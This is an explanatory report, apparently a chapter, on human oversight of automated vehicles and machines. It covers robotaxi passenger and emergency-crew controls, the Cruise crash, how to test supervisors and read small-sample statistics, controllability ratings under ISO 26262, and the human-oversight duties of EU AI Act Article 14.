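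In the meantime, American companies rely mainly on voluntary guidance. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for remote assistance in 2023. In 2025 the German certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against it, visited one of its centres and confirmed that staff assisted the cars rather than driving them. Such an audit can confirm that a company trains its people as it claims, but this one did not prevent the backlog in San Francisco a few weeks after Waymo announced the result. A regulator could ask for a more demanding test, in which the company simulates a city-wide power cut with its normal night staff and reports how long the last car waits.

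## Give passengers and emergency crews ways to intervene

Remote staff see a driverless car only through its cameras, so a passenger, police officer or firefighter may notice trouble first. These people need ways to intervene too, but the designer can't choose who they are, can train only some of them and can't count on any of them to act.

### What a passenger can be asked to do

A passenger isn't driving and may be a child, drunk, disabled or asleep. A passenger in the back seat sees only part of the street and may not know what is behind the car. The car's safety therefore can't depend on passengers noticing hazards, and any command they can give has to be reasonably safe even if they give it by mistake.

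This favours commands that express a wish and leave the car to work out how to carry it out.

| Command | What the passenger has to know | What the car or its staff still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | That they want to get out | Find a place to stop and check the traffic |
| Change destination | Where they want to go | Plan the route |
| Call for help | That something is wrong | Find out what it is and send the right people |
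| Open the doors | That they want to get out | Stop first, and check for cyclists |

Designers should not let passengers steer, accelerate or brake hard, because these actions require knowledge of the surrounding traffic. Age limits exclude only some unsuitable passengers. Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules* bar children under 13 and don't let those aged 13 to 17 ride unaccompanied, but people who are too drunk to drive have good reason to take a taxi.

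### The controls in current robotaxis

Waymo's *In-car features* tells riders that they may use the screens, seats and windows, and that all other controls are off-limits. To end a trip early, riders tap "Pull over" in the app or in the cabin preferences on the car's screen. The car then looks for a safe place to stop, and riders can cancel the request. Another version of the page describes a "Pull over" button directly on the passenger screen, which is better for a frightened rider who has never opened the preferences.

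Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. According to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026), riders can use the touchscreen, the app or a physical Stop button on the ceiling to ask it to pull over. The Stop button also ends the ride and connects them to support staff. It sits between two lamps that riders switch on by touching the lens, so someone reaching for a light in the dark could easily press it by mistake.

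Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) shows a touchscreen beside each seat of the company's four-seat robotaxi and an emergency call button above each row. A physical button helps people who can't use a touchscreen, but passengers can press it by accident. Evinced, an accessibility company, describes a ride with a blind passenger who found Braille only on the emergency button. When she tried to read it, the pressure of her fingers placed a call. Putting the Braille beside the button, or requiring a longer press with a spoken confirmation, would probably have prevented this.

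### Why "stop" usually means "pull over"

A car that stops where it is may leave its passenger in a live traffic lane. All the ordinary stop commands in Waymo's cars and Tesla's Cybercab therefore make the car look for a safe place to stop. Tesla warns that this may take longer on a highway.

Sometimes a passenger can't wait for the car to reach a safe place to stop, because the cabin is filling with smoke, the car is driving into floodwater, or a coat is caught in the door. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 3 metres per second squared stops in less than 5 seconds. If it instead drives 300 metres to the nearest safe place at 30 km/h, the passenger waits 36 seconds.

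The Cybercab has a command for such cases, but riders are unlikely to guess it. Pulling the door lever all the way up releases the door mechanically, and the car then ends the trip and stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed it may pull over instead. A light pull does not stop the car during the ride, and after arrival it opens the door. The button marked "Stop" makes the car continue to the roadside. A rider who presses it and feels the car drive on may conclude that the button has failed, pull the lever and open a door in moving traffic. A spoken "Pulling over in about 20 seconds" right after the button press would make this less likely.

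Early in Tesla's robotaxi service, an employee rode along as a safety monitor. Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's Robotaxi App and Its Features* reports that the monitor had a "Stop in Lane" command that riders lacked. This was sensible because the monitor's job was to watch the road. With no monitor on board, the designer has to give riders some version of the command or accept that nobody in the car can stop it quickly.

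Stopping can also be the wrong response, because it keeps the passenger near anyone threatening them on the street. In Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*, Waymo says riders can call emergency services through the app, speak to support staff or change their destination. But according to Waymo's guidance, the car may stay where it is until the police arrive. A single "Keep driving" command that takes the car to a busy, well-lit place would help a passenger who wants to get away more, though it can't help while someone is standing in front of the car.

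### What information does for a passenger

Passengers who can't drive may still want to know what the car is doing. In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues put 39 people in a driving simulator as passengers of an automated car that explained its actions. When the car made few errors in recognising its surroundings, people felt safer with specific explanations than with vague ones. When it made more errors, the specific explanations revealed them, and passengers became more anxious.

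In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues tested how 232 people responded when an automated car gave wrong explanations. The car drove identically in either case, but people who got wrong explanations were less comfortable relying on it and less willing to leave it in control. They also rated its driving lower.

Unlike a supervisor, a passenger who doubts the car can do little except ask it to pull over, so it makes more sense to show passengers information they can act on, such as the reason for a long wait, the car's next move and the time until it can stop. Both studies measured people's feelings in a simulation, so they can't show whether better information leads riders to end a trip at the right moments.

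### Sleeping riders

*Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo car during a six-minute trip home from a party in Los Angeles. Firefighters woke him nearly an hour after the trip had ended.

A taxi driver would have shaken him awake. In a robotaxi, an unanswered check escalates in steps:

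1. A remote assistant speaks to the rider through the car's speakers and looks at the cabin camera.
2. If the rider doesn't respond, company rules often require the assistant to call 911.
3. In Austin, Texas, dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the rider is breathing.
4. An emergency crew drives to the car, opens it and examines the rider.

Austin recorded 99 of these calls in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital. Austin officials said San Francisco had 250 cases in 2025. Robotaxi companies don't publish figures, and without the number of trips nobody can say how common the problem is.

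The calls still serve a purpose despite the low percentage, because the assistant can't tell in advance which three people are ill. But the procedure is slow as well as oversensitive, and an hour would have been far too long if Kasendar's heart had stopped.

The third step is the most promising to change. A cabin camera that shows breathing in the dark would let the assistant give the dispatcher a better answer. The car could also try to wake riders earlier, with bright lights, a vibrating seat or a call to their phone two minutes before arrival. If a rider is clearly breathing but won't wake, the company could send its own staff first and call an ambulance only if they find a problem, which would also put the cost on the company. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said in the Bloomberg article that companies lose much of their incentive to act when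 someone else takes on the responsibility.

Checks on riders are still worth having. In December 2025 a passenger gave birth in a Waymo car in San Francisco. The car detected unusual activity, and the remote assistant called her and then 911.

### How emergency crews deal with a driverless car

Police and fire crews have to identify an automated car, make it stop, get in, make sure it won't drive off and sometimes move it. Each company has its own procedure for this.

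Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* tells crews they can read the vehicle identification number through the windscreen, on the door pillar or, if the front touchscreen still works, in its software menu. Zoox (2025) prints a support number on both ends of its robotaxi, and its remote operators can play recorded messages to people outside. One message tells them to get in by breaking the glass to the right of the doors, then pulling the handle and the door at the same time. Waymo says its cars recognise police sirens and lights and pull over.

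The procedure for disabling a car can differ even within one company. Zoox (2025) tells emergency crews to disable its test cars, which are converted Toyota Highlanders, by pressing the brake pedal, confirming that the car is in Park, pressing a red button on the dashboard and checking for an "M" for manual mode on the screen. Crews can't use this procedure on Zoox's robotaxi because it has no driver's seat.

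Emergency crews can move a Cybercab with a joystick on its touchscreen after calling Tesla and showing a badge, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*. This system keeps passengers from driving the car, but it depends on a working screen, a phone connection and an available employee. Waymo's hotline was slow during the San Francisco power cut, which shows the risk of this dependence.

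Tom Dwiggins, fire chief in Chandler, Arizona, wants one standard approach for all companies. He told Bloomberg, in the report on sleeping riders, that a firefighter with four minutes to reach a scene won't look up the car's company and model. Training can't fully replace such a standard. Waymo says it has trained more than 15,000 first responders, and Tesla's *First Responder Information for Robotaxi* offers sessions in person or online. Neither company has shown how many trainees could open and disable the right car a year later. A fire department could test its crew with a timed, unannounced drill on a car they haven't seen recently.

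In an independent assessment, TÜV SÜD, which also audited Waymo's remote assistance, reviewed procedures for first responders and reported that some commercial robotaxis respond to hand signals from traffic police. That doesn't show how well they cope at a crowded scene. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the companies that some cars were driving through emergency scenes, ignoring flares and cones and obstructing ambulances. Texas had announced the month before that it would require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

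### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded in January 2024 that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had failed to locate the woman. Leaving the traffic lane is normally right after a minor side impact, but here it added to her injuries. Cruise also failed at first to tell regulators fully about the dragging, and California suspended its permits on 24 October 2023. The following month, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after certain collisions.

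The designer's mistake was to treat pulling over as safe by default. After a collision with something it can't identify, the car should stay put until a person or a reliable sensor confirms that nobody is under it or caught on it. A stationary car may be hit from behind, but moving off can be worse.

Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* partly follows this rule. When the car detects a collision, it stops in its lane, switches on its hazard lights and calls support staff, who call 911 if nobody in the car answers. But if the car keeps moving, Tesla tells passengers to tap "Pull Over". In a crash like Cruise's, that command could make the car drag a trapped person farther. A passenger who has felt an impact needs a "Stop here" command, which the screen could offer in place of "Pull Over" for the first minute after a jolt.

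### When a safe stop blocks the road

A car that has reached a minimal risk condition may still be in other people's way. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 reports of robots and driverless cars that stopped badly or did not respond properly to people. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and couldn't clear the road. During a storm in Austin, several cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. A robotaxi in Austin in March 2026 obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting.

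In 2022, San Francisco police pulled over an automated car because its headlights were off. When the officer walked away, the car drove forward a little, then stopped with its hazard lights on. Officers therefore need a visible sign that a stopped car will stay where it is.

Tandon and colleagues don't claim their record is complete. Five of its 11 entries come from a single hearing in the California legislature, and one concerns a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine. The collection shows what can go wrong, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

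They propose that cars should take directions from people at the scene. A car would recognise gestures and spoken instructions, estimate its confidence in their meaning and in the person's authority, and check that the requested movement was feasible, lawful and safe. Remote staff would help when confidence remained low. They review possible components but did not build or test the whole system. One gesture-recognition network they cite correctly identified traffic controllers' signals almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but this was under controlled conditions with a fixed set of signals. Recognition would be harder in smoke or rain, or if a firefighter waved an arm instead of using a standard signal.

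### Could an impostor direct the car?

The 97% figure concerns what a gesture means, not whether the person has the right to make it. Anyone can buy a reflective vest, so if the car obeys whoever looks official, a thief could send it into an alley and have it open its doors. But requiring proof every time will hold up real ambulances.

A designer can avoid much of this conflict by matching the check to the harm each direction could do.

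| Direction | What an impostor could do with it | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop" | Trap a passenger | None at first, but remote staff look if the stop lasts |
| "Move forward a little" | Push the car into danger | Sensors confirm a clear path, and the car moves slowly |
| "Take another road" | Divert a passenger | A closure on the city's map, or approval from remote staff |
| "Unlock" or "Let me drive" | Reach the passenger or take the car | Staff confirm the crew with its dispatcher |

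A robotaxi can obey "Stop" from anyone with little added risk, because people can already stop it by standing in front of it. It can also move a few metres at walking pace without verifying who is asking, which is enough to let many ambulances through. The passenger should hear what the car has been told to do and be able to call support before the car takes another road.

The last row requires more than a badge held up to a camera, because a badge can be copied. A call to the dispatcher is harder to fake, but the crew may not have time for one, so a mechanical door release has to work without permission when the car is on fire. An attacker could also use Zoox's release, but would have to break glass, which attracts attention on a public street.

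### Cyan lamps

People have to know that nobody is driving before they can start any of these procedures. On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed a standard for lamps that show when an automated driving system is in control. The lamps would be cyan, a blue-green distinct from the colours of brake lights, indicators, headlights and emergency vehicle lights, according to Infobae's *Carros autónomos podrían ser identificados por el color de su luz* (2026). At least one lamp would be visible from the front, each side and the rear, at a height of 38 cm or more, and none could be brighter than the parking lights, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*.

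Carmakers could choose whether to fit the lamps. NHTSA cites their value to first responders and a survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted to be able to identify automated vehicles, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). The survey is weak evidence that people would drive more safely around a marked car. In a comment on the proposal, reported in Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*, Maxim Vovenko argues that drivers who expect marked vehicles to give way may cut in front of them or brake sharply. Mercedes tested turquoise lamps on five cars in California between 2023 and 2025 to study how other drivers reacted, but such a small test can't show how people will behave once the lamps are common.

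For an emergency crew, the greater weakness is that the lamp is optional. An officer who saw a lit lamp would know that the software was driving, but a car without one might be driverless too. The lamp also wouldn't distinguish an empty robotaxi from a Level 3 car with a fallback user inside, or show whom to call. If the lamp went out only when the car could no longer drive itself, a crew could at least use it to confirm that they had disabled the car. The designer would then need a separate way to show that the lamp itself had failed.

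### Removing the manual controls

The same proposal would drop the requirement for hand-operated controls for turn signals, hazard lights and headlight beams in vehicles without manual driving controls. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announces a separate proposal that would remove the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in these vehicles. They would still have to meet the same stopping distances. The existing requirements would still apply to vehicles with a steering wheel and pedals.

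Jalopnik notes that the lighting changes suit the Cybercab well and sarcastically links them to Elon Musk's political donations, but it offers no evidence of a connection. NHTSA has opened an audit of how Tesla certified the Cybercab under the current rules, which require mirrors and pedals that the car lacks.

Removing these controls makes sense for passengers, since a drunk or curious rider could cause a crash by pressing the brake pedal, but emergency crews lose more. A firefighter who finds a broken-down robotaxi in a traffic lane may want to switch on its hazard lights, and crews disabling a Zoox test car begin with the brake pedal. NHTSA says the braking tests ensure that a vehicle can stop when commanded, but the tests don't determine who can give that command without a pedal. As a replacement, the agency could require every driverless vehicle to have a covered switch in the same place,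 reachable from outside, that applies the parking brake, cuts drive power and turns on the hazard lights. The switch would have to work without a phone call, and because anyone could misuse it, it should take effect only when the vehicle is already stationary.

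## Test whether the supervision works

A supervisor with a clear view, a working override and enough time can still let a failure through. Designers have to test people and machine together to find out how often this happens. *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval* (Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues, 2021) recommends this for approving cars, because road safety depends on how the driver and the automation behave together. It also found that most guidelines for car displays suggest improvements without defining a good enough score. Somebody therefore has to choose the pass mark, and choosing one below 100% means accepting that some people will come to harm.

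### What to measure

| Measure | How to get it | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Missed failures | Plant known faults and count those the person doesn't correct in time | How people cope with faults the tester didn't think of |
| False interventions | Count overrides per hour when the machine was right | Whether the person had good reason for doubt |
| Response time | Time from the first visible sign of the fault to the first useful action | Whether it was the right action |
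| Quality of the recovery | Record the closest approach, the hardest braking and the time until the machine is steady | Whether the person understood the problem or was lucky |
| Awareness | Freeze the task and ask questions | Whether the person would have acted on what they knew |
| Workload | Use a questionnaire such as NASA-TLX | Whether the person was watching |

The number of missed failures means little without the number of false interventions, because an operator who stops the machine every few minutes will miss few failures but get little work done. Measuring response time from the alarm leaves out failures the machine doesn't detect, which are the ones where the supervisor matters most.

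To judge how well people recover, the tester needs to know how they do without the automation. When researchers had drivers approach a stationary target, people driving normally could generally avoid it, but 15% of those using one Level 2 system hit it and about half came within a second of a collision. Without the comparison, the carmaker could have said the test was too hard.

The best-known measure of awareness is Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The tester stops a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, blanks the screens and asks questions such as "Where is the nearest car behind you?", "Is it gaining on you?" and "Will you have to change lanes soon?" The tester then compares the answers with what was happening in the simulation. This measures knowledge directly, but participants learn from the questions what to watch, so they may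 do better at later freezes. The method works mainly in simulators because testers can't pause traffic on a real motorway.

Self-rating is quicker and works on the road, but people can't report what they failed to notice. Endsley, Selcon and colleagues compared SAGAT with a common self-rating scale in 1998 and found that the scores did not correlate. The self-ratings were more closely related to how confident people felt. This may explain why the people who wore the vibrating vest in front of blank screens rated themselves highly.

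NASA's Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) asks people to rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version, they also compare the scales in pairs to weight them, but many researchers just average the ratings. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (2021) used the questionnaire after each simulated drive. A single score for a whole drive can hide ten seconds of panic in an otherwise boring half hour. A low score may come from a good display or from a driver who has stopped watching.

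### Why short sessions overstate performance

Many takeover experiments test young people for a short time. *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving* (2020) tested 102 university students, with an average age of 23, for about an hour each. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) recruited 41 people from a local university, also with an average age of 23. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) tested 24 people from Delft University of Technology in a simulator, all of whom had to see well without glasses. It usefully compares what drivers felt with how they drove, but acknowledges that such a small and uniform group limits how far the results apply. None of the 167 people in these experiments was older than 38.

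The 102 students had also hardly ever used lane-keeping assistance, averaging 1.5 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). They therefore had little chance to become complacent about it before the test, unlike an owner who has used it every day for a year.

Instructions can also remove the surprise. In *Vehicle Automation Field Test* (2020), 15 volunteers drove on a test track with automated lane keeping. The researchers explained the procedure, trained them and told them to leave the system on until they received a request to take over. The request came 20 seconds after they let go of the wheel, and the drive lasted ten minutes. Such an experiment can compare responses to different tasks, but these drivers knew a request was coming and had no time to get bored.

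Drivers react much faster when they expect to brake. In a 2000 review of braking studies, the psychologist Marc Green estimated that they then take about 0.7 seconds to brake, compared with about 1.5 seconds when something surprises them. At 100 km/h, the extra time adds about 22 metres to the stopping distance.

The simulator may be less of a problem than the briefing. In *Transition to manual: Comparing simulator with on-road control transitions* (2017), Eriksson, Banks and Stanton had 26 people hand over and resume control in a simulator and 12 do so in a Tesla on a motorway. The times in the two settings correlated strongly, although drivers generally resumed control faster on the road. Professional drivers also judged two steering-assistance systems much the same way in a high-fidelity simulator as in a real car.

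These results support using simulators to compare two designs. They give weaker support for using simulators to measure exact response times, and they don't show how people react in a real emergency, because the Tesla drivers took over when prompted, in non-urgent situations. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers Level 2 systems, has an annex on how to judge the credibility of virtual tests. A manufacturer can check its simulator by repeating a few of the tests on a track.

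### A test with a real surprise

The following plan is for a Level 2 car, but it can be adapted to a robot or a control room.

1. Recruit people like the future customers, including older drivers, people who wear glasses and people with no interest in technology. Leave out the company's own staff. Set the pass mark and the reasons for excluding anyone before the first session.
2. Tell participants truthfully what the system does and that they remain responsible for the driving, but not when or how it will fail. An ethics committee has to approve this, and participants should get a full explanation afterwards.
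3. Let them use the car for several weeks on ordinary trips while it records their gaze, their overrides and the warnings they receive.
4. After at least an hour of uneventful driving on a test track, make the system fail without an alarm. For example, it could drift out of its lane or fail to brake for a soft dummy car. A trained safety driver with a second set of controls should be ready to prevent harm.
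5. Put a group of people driving manually into the same situation.
6. Bring everyone back several weeks later and cause a different failure, again without warning.

Each person can experience a first failure only once, so the tester should report responses to it separately. Responses to the later failure show whether people have learned from the first or drifted back to their old habits. Averaging the two would hide the result that best predicts how an owner who has never seen the system fail will respond.

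In a control room, the tester can introduce a fault during an ordinary shift without telling the supervisor. For example, a simulated delivery robot might report that it is idle when it is stuck. Half the tests should take place late in the shift, and some while the supervisor is busy with another robot.

### What 20 successes out of 20 prove

Suppose 20 people take the test and all of them cope. If each person has a probability p of coping, the chance that all 20 do so is p multiplied by itself 20 times. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest success rate that the result leaves plausible:

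p = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.86

If the true success rate were below 86%, a perfect result would occur less than one time in 20. The test therefore supports the claim that at least 86% of similar people would cope in the same situation, but not that everyone would.

| People tested, all successful | 95% lower bound on the success rate | Uncaught failures still plausible per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 86% | 139 |
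| 29 | 90% | 98 |
| 59 | 95% | 50 |
| 299 | 99% | 10 |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 1 |

If each car in a fleet of 100,000 has one failure a year that its driver must catch, and drivers catch 86% of them, about 14,000 failures a year will go uncaught. An unsafe design can also pass a test by luck. If one driver in ten would crash, there is a 12% chance that all 20 drivers in a test avoid crashing.

Larger tests soon become impractical. Even if 99.9% of drivers can cope, a test that requires all 299 participants to succeed has about a one in four chance of failing. Testing the same 20 people 15 times each cannot replace a larger test, because someone who tends to look away will do so repeatedly.

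Excluding participants matters just as much. If 22 people took part and the company left out two who crashed, on the grounds that they "hadn't followed the instructions", the result would look like 20 out of 20. But failure to follow instructions is one of the things the test should measure. With those two included, the lower bound falls from 86% to 74%.

### When the machine rarely fails

Suppose a machine has a dangerous failure once in 10,000 hours, and its supervisor catches 90% of them. Harm may then follow once in 100,000 hours:

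1/10,000 × 0.10 = 1/100,000

Suppose the automation fails once every 10,000 hours and drivers catch 90% of failures. If 100,000 cars are each driven 300 hours a year, they will have 3,000 failures a year, and drivers will miss 300 of them. But the 90% figure often comes from a test in which failures were far more frequent. Each owner would see a failure only once every 33 years on average. If owners catch only half of the failures, they will miss 1,500 a year.

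The multiplication also assumes that the person and the machine fail for different reasons, but low sun can blind a camera and a driver at once. After the fatal Williston crash, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of a lorry trailer against a bright sky. Suppose one failure in five has a cause that also affects the supervisor, and that the supervisor catches only 20% of these failures and 90% of the rest. The supervisor then misses 24% of all failures, and harm may follow about once every 42,000 hours.

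*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that, as part of the safety analysis, engineers look for faults that make the car's fallback less reliable and also make its behaviour harder for people to anticipate. A failed position sensor, for instance, could disturb both the automatic stop and the path shown to the driver.

*Keeping the Driver in the Loop* (Banks, Shaw and Large) cites a calculation that an automated vehicle would need to travel 725,000 miles (about 1.2 million km) without a crash to show, with 99% confidence, that it crashes less often than human-driven vehicles. For fatal crashes alone, the figure is 300 million miles. Tests before sale can reveal a bad design, but the manufacturer has to keep measuring how often drivers catch the system's errors in customers' cars to know whether that rate holds after sale.

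### How much credit standards give to people

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, known as ISO 26262, lets carmakers take account of what drivers can do when the electronics malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and for controllability, which is the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. Controllability has four classes:

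- C0 means that people can generally control the situation.
- C1 means that at least 99% of drivers can usually avoid harm.
- C2 means that at least 90% can.
- C3 means that fewer than 90% can.

Together, the ratings set an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lightest requirements to D for the strictest. For a life-threatening hazard in a common driving situation, C1 leads to ASIL B, C2 to ASIL C, and C3 to ASIL D. The target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours at ASIL D and fewer than one per 10 million hours at ASIL B.

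NHTSA applied this method to a generic lane-centring system. In a Level 2 car, an unexpected loss of steering help needs only ASIL B if the driver is engaged, but ASIL D if not. A carmaker who assumes an attentive driver can therefore build the electronics to a lower standard, but the evidence on attention in partly automated cars makes that assumption hard to defend. The analysts also doubted that a Level 2 driver can always take over immediately. Excessive steering that pushes the car out of its lane needs ASIL D even with an engaged driver.

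The usual evidence for controllability is weak. A European code of practice from 2009 accepts 20 successes in 20 tests as enough for C2, although that result supports a success rate of only about 86% and C2 requires at least 90%. Proving C1 would require testing 299 people without a failure, so carmakers commonly rely on expert judgement to decide between C1 and C2. The standard's guidance also assumes that the driver is fit to drive, but the driver in the Philadelphia crash was not.

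ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but neither Ford in the 2024 crashes had a faulty sensor. Its companion, ISO 21448, covers foreseeable misuse and systems that work as designed but can't handle a situation. EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), a code of practice from the European carmakers' research association, explains that this misuse includes inattention at Level 2 and mode confusion. A manufacturer therefore can't treat driver inattention as outside its responsibility.

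Other industries count human action as a safeguard under different conditions. Under ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, it matters whether a person could avoid the hazard. If they could, and the injury would be serious and exposure is frequent, the required performance level drops by one step, which allows roughly ten times as many dangerous failures. In chemical plants, engineers usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm prevents at most nine in ten accidents. They also require an alarm that is independent of the original fault, a practised procedure and enough time to respond, often ten minutes or more. German nuclear rules are stricter and require safety systems to manage without operator action for the first 30 minutes of an accident.

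A driver who is steering can correct a fault in less than a second, so it was reasonable for ISO 26262 to give credit for quick reactions. A driver who is only supervising is more like the plant operator, but doesn't have ten minutes to respond. Designers should therefore first calculate the risk with no credit for the supervisor, then add only as much credit as tests with supervising drivers support.

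### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
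- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or ignore, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

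These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants.

Even then, Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars. Vehicles stay under their own approval rules, and the European Commission is to take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules. The 2024 text applied Article 14 to certain AI safety components in machinery, so a robot maker needs to check the amended version. The Machinery Regulation's duties on supervision start earlier, in January 2027.

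The article sets out what people must be able to do, but not what share of faults they must catch, how fast they must respond or how to test them. Its requirement to keep people aware of over-reliance is also weak protection. Parasuraman and colleagues warned participants that the computer would miss some faults, and many still failed to catch the ones it missed.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

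In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, such as those used in decisions about bail or benefits. He concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them. He argues that the policies do further harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable, because officials can point to the person overseeing the algorithm instead of fixing or rejecting it.

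Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify the choice and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and reject the proposal. His cases concern decisions about people, where an error may never be noticed. A car leaving its lane is easier to notice, so people supervising vehicles may do somewhat better. But his argument about legitimacy fits Level 2 well, because requiring drivers to watch the road allows a carmaker to sell a system that can't detect every stopped car.

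A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and its makers even though the operator had little control. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many early accounts blamed the operators, who didn't realise that a valve was stuck open. The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the command to close.

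Banks and colleagues say part of the problem is that investigators often examine each subsystem separately. If each one worked as specified, "human error" is the only explanation left. According to the paper, NHTSA reached this conclusion about the Williston crash. The NTSB considered how the driver and the car worked together, and found that a design that let the driver disengage for long periods also contributed.

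Sometimes the operator does deserve blame. The Uber operator in Tempe was streaming a television programme, and it is fair to hold her responsible for that and also to ask why only she faced criminal charges. Elish's argument is strongest when the person behaved as an ordinary supervisor would and the designer could have predicted it.

One reply to Green is that a duty of effective oversight can also give a regulator grounds to reject a bad system, if somebody defines "effective". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions. The person overseeing the system needs the power to change what it does, enough knowledge of the situation, enough self-control to act on that knowledge, and intentions that fit the role. A passenger who can only ask a robotaxi to pull over has little power over it. A remote assistant with a single camera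 view may not know enough about the situation. A supervisor who has been on shift for 11 hours may lack self-control. A factory supervisor who loses a bonus whenever production stops has a reason not to press the stop button.

*Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 articles on safety-critical systems and found that researchers use "oversight" to mean much the same as "transparency". The paper objects to this because a supervisor needs the authority and ability to step in, as well as a view of what the system is doing. The 12 articles came from a 2022 search for another project, so they provide little evidence of how companies are responding to the AI Act.

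Green's criticism still stands, but these conditions turn it into questions that a company can answer with evidence. If the answers are poor, the regulator should treat the system as unsupervised. A company that can't show that people catch a failure would then have to prevent it by technical means or restrict where the system operates.

### What an assessor should ask to see

EUCAR's code of practice provides a useful starting point, with questions about representative samples, controllability and long-term effects. But the main questions have yes-or-no answers. A company can truthfully say that it is investigating whether drivers lose skill, even if the investigation shows that they do. An assessor should ask for the results instead:

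- A list of every failure that a person is supposed to catch, with the seconds available and the time people actually took.
- The outcome of the first unannounced failure for each participant, including those the company excluded, with the 95% lower bound.
- The participants' ages, eyesight, experience with the system and connection to the company.
- The risk calculation with and without credit for the supervisor, and the conditions that could affect both the supervisor and the machine.
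- Proof that the override works from start to finish with all the alarms sounding, including the restart.
- The staffing, workload and skills on an ordinary night shift. Preston and colleagues want safety evidence to cover such working conditions as well as the technology.
- Records of real overrides, with what happened afterwards to the people who stopped the machine without need. If they were punished, others will hesitate.
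- A sample accident record that shows who or what was in control, what the display showed and how long the person had to act.
- Catch rates from machines already in use, and the rate below which the company will restrict the function or switch it off.
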